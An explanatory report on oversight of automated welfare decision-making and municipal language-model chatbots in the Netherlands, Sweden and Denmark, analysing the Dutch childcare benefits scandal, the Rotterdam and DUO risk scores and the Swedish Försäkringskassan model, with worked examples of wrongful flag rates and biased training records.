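# Oversight of language models in public services: lessons from Dutch and Nordic welfare automation

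## What was automated, and what are municipalities deploying now?

Welfare authorities in the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark have used software for years to calculate and pay benefits and to choose which claimants to check for fraud. Much of this is automated decision-making, in which software settles a case, or a step in it, without an official deciding that case. More recently, municipalities in the same countries have started using language models, AI systems that generate text from a prompt, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Some help officials write, and others run municipal chatbots, which answer residents by text or voice on the municipality's website, on WhatsApp or by phone.

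The older systems led to lawsuits and audits, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal they led the tax authority to wrongly treat thousands of parents as fraudsters. How far the lessons apply to a chatbot depends on what each system produces, who acts on the output, and whether anyone can check it afterwards.

### Who runs welfare

In the Netherlands and Sweden, municipalities handle social assistance, the means-tested payment of last resort. National agencies handle most other benefits. During the years of the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch Tax Administration collected taxes and also paid the allowances for childcare, rent and health insurance. In Sweden, Försäkringskassan, the Social Insurance Agency, pays sickness and parental benefits, among others.

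Denmark has centralised more. Between October 2012 and March 2013, it moved family benefits, parental leave pay, the state pension and housing benefit from its 98 municipalities to a new authority, Udbetaling Danmark, according to the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen. The pension institution ATP administers the authority (Netcompany, the software supplier, *Child benefits and child support*). The responsible minister explained in a 2014 reply to a parliamentary question (Ministeriet for Børn, Ligestilling, Integration og Sociale Forhold, *Spørgsmål nr. 336*) that Udbetaling Danmark handles benefits that depend mainly on objective criteria. Software can look up a person's age or registered income much more easily than it can assess whether someone has tried hard enough to find work. Municipalities kept cash assistance, which can depend on that kind of judgement. Danes have had to apply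 online for most public services and benefits since 2015, according to the study *Digitalisering og administrative byrder*, so most claims reach the authorities as data that software can process.

### Four uses of software

The simplest use is rule-based automation, which applies fixed, written rules. It includes software robots that copy an official's clicks. Such a robot opens an application, copies the income into the case system, compares it with the limit and enters the result. *Sweden*, by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes a robot in Nacka, near Stockholm, that follows 200 rules for decisions on economic support. The output is a decision or a finished step towards one. An official may still sign it off, but Ranerup and Henriksen found in *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making* that the robot in Trelleborg decided and paid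 some social assistance claims and left refusals to caseworkers. A wrong rule or income figure leads to a wrong payment or an unjustified refusal. A wrong rule also affects everyone in the same position, which makes the harm larger but the pattern easier to spot.

A risk score estimates how likely a person's claim is to contain an error or fraud, and the authority uses it to choose whom to investigate. In a report to the Swedish government on its AI work, Försäkringskassan (2025) said that it uses risk profiles mostly after payment, to check that people are still entitled to their money. For some benefits it also checks before payment, including temporary parental benefit, which parents claim when they stay home with a sick child. To a limited extent, it builds the profiles with supervised machine learning, in which software derives patterns from past cases with known outcomes. An investigator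 acts on the result. A parent with a correct claim may therefore have to produce documents and wait for the money, and the harm is greater if the investigator treats the selection itself as a sign of guilt.

The wrongful flag rate is the share of people with correct claims whom a system selects for investigation. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, 900 of them correctly, and the system selects 150: 90 with correct claims and 60 with errors. The wrongful flag rate is 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent. But 90 of the 150 people investigated, or 60 per cent, have correct claims. Both figures describe the same system, and an authority that wants to look good will quote the lower figure. The rate can also differ between groups. Deleting nationality from the data does not prevent this, because a permitted variable can be a proxy that tracks a protected trait, as language skill tracks migration background.

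In Sweden, mostly national agencies have used risk scoring, but it may extend to municipal payments. The government bill *Förbättrade förutsättningar för kommuner att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar från välfärdssystemen* (Regeringen, March 2026) proposed extending a national payments agency's data analysis to municipal benefits and requiring municipalities to supply the data.

Drafting text for officials is a newer use. Swedish caseworkers must document every social assistance case, and it often becomes hard to get an overview of a returning client's file. Sundsvalls kommun (2025) described a tool, then under development, that drafts investigations and memos from material an official uploads. A separate prompt generates the text under each heading, and some prompts use the output of others. The official can regenerate the text under any heading, then opens the draft in Word, checks all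 of it and corrects it. The municipality demonstrated the tool on memos for its politicians, and social assistance was among the intended uses. It reported that quality had risen markedly but gave no figures.

Here the official acts on the output, so an error reaches the resident only if the official misses it. A draft that misstates someone's income can enter the case file and then the decision. A draft may also contain a fabrication, a fluent statement or reference with no basis in fact, such as a legal provision that does not exist. The safeguard is human review, the requirement that an official check a system's output before it affects someone. Its weak point is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Försäkringskassan warned that this risk rises as a system becomes less transparent.

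Much of the drafting has little to do with benefit decisions. *Zo zetten gemeenteambtenaren generatieve AI in* (van Trigt, 2026) reports that Amsterdam's officials like to use their assistant, ChatAmsterdam, to tone down angry emails. The same kind of tool can also help with benefit decisions, so it is hard for a municipality to say where harmless use ends.

In the fourth use, software answers a resident directly. The small Dutch municipality of Wijchen has run a website chatbot, Robin, since January 2025. If a resident asks whether savings rule out social assistance, Robin replies with a few sentences of text, and the resident acts on them without an official in between. A resident who gets a wrong answer may never apply, and the municipality will then have no application or refusal on file. An employee checks answers afterwards, according to Wijchen's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Chatbot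 municipal website* (2025). This can improve the next answer, but it is not human review in the sense above, because the resident has already read the first one. Other municipalities use other channels. Hilversum's bot works through WhatsApp (Algorithm Register, *Chatbot Hilly 1.0*, 2025), and callers to Doesburg reach a phone agent that introduces itself as AI (van Trigt, *In Doesburg neemt AI de telefoon op*, 2026).

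### How far the uses have spread

Sweden has the best data. AlgorithmWatch cites a count showing that 16 of the country's 290 municipalities used software robots in social assistance in 2019. *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2026*, a survey by the National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen), found that 46 per cent of responding municipalities had automated at least one process in social assistance, down from 53 per cent in 2025. The survey also counts administrative steps such as payments, and its respondents change from year to year, so both the rise since 2019 and the recent fall are approximate. Only 10 per cent had an automated decision function anywhere in social services, the same share as the year before.

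The survey counted AI separately, using a definition that excluded fixed-rule robots. Twenty per cent of municipalities had introduced AI in social services and municipal health care, and another 28 per cent were piloting it or had introduced it in part. The most common tools were assistants for finding information, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, followed by tools that help with notes and text. Among municipalities already using AI, 20 per cent used it to assess needs and handle cases under the Social Services Act, while 54 per cent of those planning to start within twelve months intended to use it for this purpose.

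*Guide om brug af generativ AI* (2025), from the Danish municipalities' association KL, says only that many municipalities have tried generative AI or use it. The Netherlands has had a public national register in which authorities describe the algorithms they use since December 2022, according to Divosa (2024), the association of Dutch managers in municipal social services. The register cannot be used as a complete count of these algorithms because taking part was not yet compulsory, as Gemeente Beuningen (2025) noted in its AI policy.

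### How a chatbot with retrieval produces an answer

A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then generates new text one word or part of a word at a time. The text it learned from may contain little or nothing about the rules of one small town. Most municipal chatbots therefore add retrieval, in which software fetches passages from chosen documents and gives them to the language model to base its answer on. Gemeente Montferland's *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes / Data Protection Impact Assessment Chatbot Mai* (2024) sets out the process for a website chatbot in the east of the Netherlands, which runs as follows.

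1. The municipality chooses the sources. Montferland uses its website, its general local bylaw and some additional documents. Software turns the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and stores them in a database.
2. A resident types a question. A language model classifies what the resident wants and rewrites the question into a form that suits the search.
3. Software turns the rewritten question into numbers in the same way and picks out the stored passages whose numbers lie closest to it.
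4. The system sends the resident's original question, together with those passages, to a language model.
5. The model generates an answer, which appears on the resident's screen. The system stores the exchange, along with any thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the resident.

Each step can go wrong separately. The web page may be out of date, or the search may fetch the rule for couples when the resident lives alone. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may drop a condition or add one. Retrieval makes fabrication less likely because the model is given the relevant text, but nothing in the process forces the answer to match it. Wijchen warns of wrong answers in its register entry for this reason, and a paper by Københavns Kommune, the city of Copenhagen, cites Denmark's data ethics council as saying that errors are unavoidable in language models. The paper concludes that a city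 has to decide which errors, and how many, it can accept in a given use.

Montferland's document is an impact assessment, a written study of how a system would affect privacy or fundamental rights, made before the system is used. Its risk section lists only the failure to delete personal data in time, which it rates as negligible. It does not list wrong answers as a risk.

### What can be recomputed

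A social assistance rule might pay the difference between a fixed norm and a household's income. With a norm of 1,400 euros and an income of 500, the payment is 900. Any official or judge who has the rule and the two figures can repeat the calculation years later and get the same result. A risk score is harder to explain, especially if machine learning produced it, but it can also be reproduced from the same data and the same version of the scoring model. Such checks were possible in principle, although authorities did not always keep the data and model or let outsiders see them.

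A chatbot answers in free text that varies. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and usually picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An operator can reduce the randomness, but the answer may still change if a resident words the question differently and triggers a different search, or if the supplier replaces the model. Most of this variation is harmless, but it matters when it changes whether a resident is advised to apply.

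Gem, an older Dutch municipal chatbot, gives nationally fixed answers or refers people to an employee, according to its entry in the Algorithm Register. An auditor could therefore read every answer Gem can give. No such list exists for a language model, so the only reliable evidence of what a resident read is the chat log, the stored record of prompts and answers. The Algorithm Register's *Chatbot* states that Gorinchem keeps its chatbot's conversations for three months, so a resident who discovers a mistake after that will need a screenshot as evidence.

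### The overseers

Several institutions can call a welfare authority to account, and their powers differ a good deal.

Administrative courts can overturn a benefit decision and order an authority to release documents. Denmark has no separate administrative courts. Complaints about Udbetaling Danmark go to an appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, and disputes can continue in the ordinary courts.

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They can demand information, prohibit a use of personal data and impose fines. AlgorithmWatch reports that Sweden's first GDPR fine, 200,000 kronor, went to the municipality of Skellefteå after a school used face recognition to register the attendance of 22 students. One of the breaches was that the municipality had no documented impact assessment.

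Parliamentary ombudsmen investigate complaints about authorities and publish their criticism, but they cannot change a decision. National audit offices examine whether state agencies' systems work and are worth their cost, and report to parliament. The audit offices do not settle individual cases, and municipalities mostly answer to local auditors.

Freedom-of-information law gives anyone the right to request official documents, within limits such as privacy. The answers depend on the question. In November 2019, AlgorithmWatch's researchers asked 321 Swedish agencies and supporting units whether they used automated decision-making. Of these, 213 replied, only 15 of those said yes, and several asked what the term meant. The Dutch law, the Woo, can also cover officials' conversations with ChatGPT or Copilot, as Hartholt (2026) reported in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar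 worden via Woo*. Deleting the chat logs can have legal consequences, but Dutch authorities still lack practical guidelines for handling them.

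## Why did Dutch fraud scoring harm people who had done nothing wrong?

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch Tax Administration used a risk score that rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risk. The score only determined whose application an official would check. Checks became ruinous because of how the authority interpreted the law and how its staff treated parents. These practices also harmed thousands of people whom the model had probably never selected.

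### A small error could cost a year's benefit

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The benefit can cover up to 96 per cent of the cost for families on low incomes and 33.3 per cent for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The parent pays the rest, known as the personal contribution. The Tax Administration pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so some repayment is normal.

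The law had no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), traces this to 2004, when the Council of State recommended such a clause and the cabinet refused. The cabinet argued, in effect, that an authority making so many payments had to process them mechanically.

In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero if a parent had not paid the personal contribution. He answered that it could award part of the benefit and should judge each case on its merits, though he called the strict reading arguable. The authority chose the strict reading, and later also reclaimed a full year's benefit over administrative errors such as a missing signature. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, allowed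 this until October 2019.

Suppose a low-income family's childcare costs 10,000 euros a year. The benefit covers 9,600 and the family owes the other 400, but pays only 300. Recalculating the benefit from the 9,900 euros actually paid would reduce it to 9,504, so the family would repay 96 euros. Under what the inquiry called the "all or nothing" approach, the family would repay all 9,600. A high-income family that made the same mistake would repay about 3,330, because it had received less.

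### How the model picked applications

In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare allowances through fake addresses. The case did not involve childcare, but the cabinet responded with stricter checks on benefits generally. The Tax Administration received €25 million for extra checks and was expected to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, because the Tax Administration needed the money back whether or not its suspicions were correct.

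The authority began using its risk classification model the same year. The developers had compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and the software derived a score from several dozen indicators, such as the number of children. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Each month the model scored all applications and changes, and the 100 with the highest scores went to an official for a manual check, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

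The official received no explanation of the score. Had she known that a flag rested on a mismatch between two figures, for example, she could have checked them and closed the case. Knowing only that the score was high, she had to look for something wrong, and childcare benefit had so many conditions that there was often something to find. Amnesty International found that the authority suspended parents' payments and asked them for more evidence, but consistently refused to tell them what was missing.

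From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals with Dutch nationality counted as Dutch. For non-Dutch applicants, the indicator could raise the score in combination with other indicators. The government argued to Amnesty that considering citizenship in this way did not make nationality a risk factor. This argument is weak because the indicator divided applicants only by nationality.

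A foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully to be entitled to the benefit, so nationality has some bearing on entitlement. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality meets that condition as a Dutch parent does, but the nationality indicator treated them differently. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the tax authority could have used a narrower indicator that combined nationality with residence status. It found the indicator used unlawful and discriminatory, and the minister accepted the findings.

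Staff also used nationality outside the model. In 2014, after a fraud alert that according to Amnesty concerned 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved data on everyone of that nationality who had applied for a benefit. The search found 6,074 people who had applied for childcare benefit, and it could include people who were also Dutch. Such searches were the second violation for which the authority was fined. The third was keeping Dutch citizens' other nationalities on file until June 2020, although the authority had no use for them. The fine for all three was €2.75 million.

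In April 2022 the Tax Administration received a larger fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist on which it recorded suspicions of fraud. It had no legal basis for the list, secured it badly and often entered wrong data, so people were wrongly registered as possible fraudsters (EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*). WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) adds that an internal investigation found that staff had been told to use people's nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud.

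### Group checks, labels and appeals

Many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. In 2013 the Tax Administration set up a team to find organisers of large-scale fraud, and the team investigated childcare organisations and childminder agencies. Where the authority saw a risk of fraud, it stopped the benefits of all the parents concerned, sometimes without warning and before checking any family's file. Officials called this "80% wrong/20% correct". They had no data to support the ratio, but it meant that they expected some of the parents to be innocent. In the CAF 11 case, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the authority still pursued the parents. By the end of 2019, 280 of the 287 parents had received compensation.

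A second decision determined how a parent could repay. Someone with an ordinary benefit debt could ask for instalments that matched their income, and after two years the payments stopped, although the authority could still deduct the remainder from later benefits and tax refunds. If officials thought the debt came from malice or gross negligence, the parent had to repay all of it in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the family in the example above, that meant 400 euros a month. If they fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

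Between 2012 and 2019 the Tax Administration applied this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A random check later found it unjustified in 94 per cent of cases. These include cases in which officials had failed to record a reason or to tell the parents what it was, so not all of these people were proven innocent, but the figure does show how little the authority needed to treat someone as a fraudster. A memo of February 2016 proposed giving the label, without verification, to everyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, in order to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. Amnesty International describes this as established practice, but the House of Representatives inquiry could not say what became of the proposal.

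Parents who objected waited far too long, and the people who reviewed their objections were not independent enough of those who had made the decisions. When parents went to court, judges applied the case law described above. Internal warnings also had little effect. In March 2017 the benefits department's own technical coordinator advised compensating the CAF 11 parents, but the management team did not do so, and nobody told the state secretary, Eric Wiebes. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation that August. Less than a month later, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later told the inquiry under oath that this had been an idiotic answer.

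### How much of the harm came from the model

Neither of the two main reports divides up the blame. The parliamentary inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality, and Amnesty concentrated on the model but stated that it did not attribute all the harm to discrimination. On a rough calculation, at 100 applications a month, the model sent about 1,200 a year to an official, and roughly 3,100 during the 31 months in which it is known to have used nationality. If the monthly number stayed the same from 2013 to the end of 2019, the total was at most 8,400. Even if every one of those applicants was labelled as acting with malice or gross negligence, most of the 25,000 to 35,000 people given that label must have come to the authority's attention in some other way.

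The group checks and the all-or-nothing approach would have ruined families even without the model. If the tax office had not taken the all-or-nothing approach, a parent whom the model had unfairly selected would have faced a delay, an intrusive check and perhaps a bill for 96 euros. That parent would still have suffered discrimination, because the selection itself was discriminatory. Removing nationality from the model was therefore necessary, but it could not have prevented most of the financial damage.

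The 2020 inquiry criticised the legislator and the administrative courts as well as the Tax Administration. A broader House of Representatives inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"), examined fraud policy across public services. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports its finding that stricter legislation had led agencies to punish innocent mistakes harshly, while digitisation and budget cuts had left people who struggled with forms with less help. With less help, these people were more likely to make the mistakes that agencies now punished more harshly.

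### Compensation, still unfinished

The cabinet promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, then resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). The ministry is not reclaiming the money. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the mistaken payments, which delayed help for the real victims.

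Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, and the cabinet wants everyone who qualifies to have an offer by the end of 2027. Four out of five choose SGH, a foundation that hears their story and works out the damage. In September 2026 it was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete at least 675 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). In October the cabinet sent parliament a bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

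A special committee found that authorities had removed between 2,000 and 3,000 children from affected families, and that the scandal had played a crucial role (Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025)). The committee spoke to 35 children and 61 parents, and concluded that none of these children would have gone into care if someone had dealt with the effects of the accusation earlier. All of them had volunteered, so the conclusion may not hold for every family whose children were removed. The government had promised to review all the removal files, but victims learned in September 2026 that it would not do so for the time being, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Three MPs noted in questions to the government that a court in The Hague had published a ruling on 25 November that holds the State liable for the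 harm to one affected parent's children (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### How correct records can mislead a model

Like many risk models, the childcare model based its scores on past applications. Scores based on such records can be misleading even if every entry is correct.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 20,000 claimants, and exactly 5 per cent of the claims in each group contain an error. In group A, investigators pick 1,000 people at random and find 50 errors. In group B, they investigate 1,000 people after tip-offs and find 150. The tip-offs were useful because they led investigators to people who were more likely than average to have made an error. The other 19,000 people in group B have 850 errors between them, a rate of about 4.5 per cent.

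A developer now trains a model on the 2,000 investigated cases. In these records the error rate is 5 per cent for group A and 15 per cent for group B, so the model learns that an error is three times as likely in group B. But these rates measure how often investigators found an error among the people they chose to investigate. They chose people from group A at random, so the recorded rate for that group equals the true rate. The recorded rate for group B also reflects the tip-offs, and the model cannot separate their effect from the true rate unless the records include the reason each case was opened.

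The next year the agency follows the model and investigates 1,500 people from group B and 500 from group A, this time without tip-offs. Both groups still have an error rate of 5 per cent, so investigators find 75 errors in group B and 25 in group A. A manager who counts errors, or euros recovered, will see three times as many in group B and conclude that the model was right. The mistake is visible only in the share of investigations that find an error, which is 5 per cent in both groups. The agency has also investigated 1,425 of the 19,000 people in group B with correct claims, a wrongful flag rate of 7.5 per cent, and 475 of the 19,000 in group A, a rate of 2.5 per cent.

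Removing group membership from the data may not help, because other variables can act as proxies for it. A better remedy is to investigate a random sample from both groups and train the model on the results, though this takes staff time and means checking people whom nobody suspects. Amsterdam later tried to correct for skewed records when it built its own model, Smart Check.

Something similar may have happened at the Tax Administration. The minister told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the nationality indicator had been added to the model because of findings from earlier checks. Staff had been searching for fraud by nationality since 2013, so those checks may well have covered a disproportionate number of foreign applicants. If officials also recorded applications as incorrect because of a missing signature, the model would have learned to find people who struggle with paperwork.

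### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used machine learning to score people who were already receiving social assistance. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model after formal and informal records requests and months of negotiation, and published the results with the magazine WIRED in 2023. Outsiders rarely get access to the model itself, which lets them test how it scores different people. With only a description, they can do little more than argue about its variables.

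According to WIRED, the city had trained the model on more than 12,000 past investigations and gave it 315 variables, including age, gender, children, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person. The reporters built profiles of typical recipients and changed their characteristics to see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children or not speaking fluent Dutch could all raise the score. The model used gender, a protected trait, directly, and language served as a proxy for migration background.

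These tests show which groups the model scored as more suspicious. Proving the scores wrong would require knowing how many people in each group really had errors in their claims, and past investigations are a poor guide to that for the reasons just given. The city could defend a group's higher scores by pointing to more errors found in that group, but that defence would be convincing only if the errors came from a random sample. Changing one characteristic at a time also has limits, because language, work history and neighbourhood tend to vary together in real life.

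Lighthouse Reports found that, for the people selected, small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and in some cases the loss of the benefit. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, a year after a court halted SyRI, a national system that linked government data to look for welfare fraud.

### Home visits to students

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who falsely claimed to have moved out, it gave students a risk score and sent inspectors to their homes. The score contained no data on migration background, but students who lived close to their parents were more likely to be chosen for inspection (Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*). This criterion had some logic, because a student whose parents live nearby has less reason to rent a room.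 But students with a migration background tend to live closer to home, so the criterion made them more likely to be chosen.

Suppose 40 per cent of students with a migration background live near their parents, and 20 per cent of other students do. If DUO visits one in ten of the students who live near their parents and nobody else, it visits 4 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. Students in the first group are twice as likely to be visited, even if fraud is equally common in both. Staff also considered whether someone lived in a student house, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). This again counted against students who rented a room from a relative.

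Students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk was low, according to figures from Statistics Netherlands (Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*). A fairer scoring formula would not have been enough, because the staff who made the final selection seem to have added a bias of their own.

After a visit, inspectors only had to make a plausible case that a student did not live at the address. They could do this by asking neighbours, for example, though many people in a block of flats do not know who lives next door. If there was any doubt, the student had to prove that they lived there.

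Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023, when they found that 98 per cent of the people who had taken DUO to court had a migration background, as Ad Valvas reported. On its own, the figure was at most suggestive, because students who sue may differ from those who pay, and the early analyses relied partly on surnames. The later evidence is much stronger. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied aggregate figures on the migration background of more than 300,000 students, according to the project timeline *DUO CUB*. By then the education minister had apologised for indirect discrimination. In October 2024, a court ruled that evidence from such discriminatory checks was invalid.

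The government set aside €61 million to refund fines and reclaimed grants to about 10,000 current and former students (Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*), or roughly €6,100 each. In April 2026 it added up to €2,000 per student for the harm of the discriminatory checks and home visits themselves, with a budget of €80 million (Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*). That budget would cover 40,000 payments at the maximum rate, so the second scheme seems to reach many students who never had to pay anything back.

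### Failures the three cases share

All three agencies treated people's circumstances as signs that their claims were wrong. These circumstances included foreign nationality, poor Dutch and living near one's parents. None of these is an error in a claim, so a flag based on them gives officials nothing specific to verify and the people under investigation nothing specific to rebut.

Being flagged then counted against people more than it should have. Both the Tax Administration and DUO left it to individuals to clear up any doubt, and the Tax Administration would not tell parents which document it wanted. Officials were supposed to correct the model's mistakes, but they worked in organisations that expected to find fraud, and experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often miss errors anyway. In Rotterdam and in the childcare scandal, a small mistake could also lead to a very large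 loss, so even a rare wrongful flag could do serious damage.

The agencies also judged their systems by their inputs. When journalists asked DUO how it could be sure that its checks did not discriminate, staff were baffled, because inspectors had never selected anyone by surname or ethnicity. Nobody at DUO had compared how often inspectors visited students from different groups, and individual complaints could not reveal a difference, because each student knew only about their own case. DUO could not have made the comparison from its own files, because it did not record migration background and needed Statistics Netherlands to link the data.

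## What went wrong in Swedish and Danish benefit agencies?

In 2018 the Swedish inspectorate ISF, which supervises the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), made the kind of comparison that DUO had not. It examined whom the agency's risk model selected and concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. Försäkringskassan rejected the conclusion and kept using machine learning for the same benefit until 2025. In 2024 reporters used the inspectorate's data to calculate how often the model had flagged parents whose claims were correct.

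In Denmark, outsiders have seen parts of the models but none of the results, so they can say much less about who was harmed. The Swedish employment service did not use a risk score, but it still wrongly withheld money.

### Whom the Swedish model flagged

Parents who claim temporary parental benefit declare on their honour that their child is ill. In *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019), Försäkringskassan acknowledged that its checks on these declarations were missing or incomplete, because checking everything was neither possible nor worth the cost. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* dates the agency's machine-learning system to 2013. The system gave each applicant a risk score and automatically referred those with the highest scores to investigators who look for deliberate fraud.

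Försäkringskassan refused to release its data, but Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained the inspectorate's copy. It covers 6,129 parents investigated in 2017 and includes the result of each investigation. The model picked 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group shows how common errors were overall.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* explains how the reporters estimated the wrongful flag rates. They scaled the random group up to all 977,730 people who applied that year. Men made up 43.94 per cent of the random group, which implies about 430,000 men and 548,000 women among the applicants. The reporters then used the share of correct claims among the randomly chosen women to estimate how many women had claimed correctly. They divided the number of women the model wrongly flagged by that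 estimate to get the women's wrongful flag rate, and did the same for men.

Each figure in the table is the first group's rate divided by the second group's, so 1 would mean equal treatment on that measure. A person with a "foreign background" was born abroad or has two parents who were.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Wrongful flag rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
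| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

Researchers call equality across groups in the first column demographic parity, and in the last column predictive parity. The model achieved neither, and wrongful flags were also far from equal across groups. The absolute rates were low because the model selected only about one applicant in 190, and most parents in every group were never investigated.

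The result for women is the hardest to defend. Random checks found that women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more than one and a half times as often, and its flags were correct slightly less often for women. For the other three groups, the agency could correctly answer that its flags were right more often than for their comparison groups. But these groups still made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people with errors in the random checks, which the reporters call a failure of equal burden. The model was also more likely to miss errors by men, graduates, people with a Swedish background and people on higher incomes.

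The data are from 2017, and the pattern may have changed since. Each characteristic came in a separate file, so nobody can tell whether women with a foreign background fared worse than women overall or people with a foreign background overall. The agency kept the model's variables secret, so the reporters could not say what caused the differences. The model may have used income, for example, or a proxy for it.

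### A test that the model could hardly fail

After the inspectorate's criticism, Försäkringskassan designed its own procedure for checking equal treatment. The first step compares a group's share of the people selected at random with its share of the people selected by the model. The group fails this step if the second share is at least double or at most half the first, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points.

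Women made up about 56 per cent of the random group. If the model selects women at 1.5 times the rate for men, they make up about 66 per cent of its selection. That ten-point rise is small enough to pass the test. The model would still pass if men's share fell from 44 per cent to just over 22 per cent, at which point the agency would be investigating about three and a half women for every man.

Only a group that fails goes on to the next step, where the agency compares the group's share of the people flagged with its share of the errors the model found. The agency accepts a gap of up to ten percentage points. In the example, women are 66 per cent of those flagged. Flags on women are correct slightly less often, so women account for about 64 per cent of the errors found, and the model passes again. This step compares the model's selections only with the errors the model itself found, and leaves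 out the random checks, which are the evidence that women make no more mistakes than men.

When Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only university graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second step, so the agency could have used the model without adjusting it. Even if a group had failed both steps, a unit in the legal department could have approved the model. Försäkringskassan confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not disclose any results.

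### How two wrong days became fraud

The agency cited the scale of cheating to justify the model and the secrecy around it. It estimates that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor a year in temporary parental benefit, 800 million of it because of deliberate fraud.

The estimate comes from a random sample of applications, which caseworkers check day by day. They found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of the applications. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although the caseworkers had not examined anyone's intentions, so a parent who misremembers which two days a child was ill counts as a fraudster.

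With a limit of two days, almost a quarter of the applications with errors count as fraudulent, or about 5 per cent of all applications. With a limit of four days, the share drops to just over 6 per cent of those with errors, or a little over 1 per cent of all applications. Försäkringskassan would not explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation would help people cheat.

Criminal justice figures give the estimate little support. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, of which about 24 per cent ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). Some of the other parents may have cheated without anyone being able to prove it. But a count of wrong days is poor evidence of intent if investigators and prosecutors so often fail to establish it after looking for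 it.

### The agency's defence and the end of the model

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the reporters' calculations. Anders Viseth, the official in charge of the algorithm, argued that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also told Computer Weekly that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the system had flagged them.

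Both statements concern the final decision, but much of the harm comes earlier. The agency can withhold payments during an investigation, and Lighthouse Reports described parents left without money for basic needs. Families who are eventually paid may still have missed the rent. Försäkringskassan also argued that its models find more errors than random selection does. That may well be right, but a model can find more errors overall and still pick too many women.

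Försäkringskassan stopped using the model in the summer of 2025, a little over a month before it replied on 5 September to questions from the data protection authority (IMY), which then closed its inquiry without a ruling (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency said it withdrew the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring it back because employers now send it data on absences.

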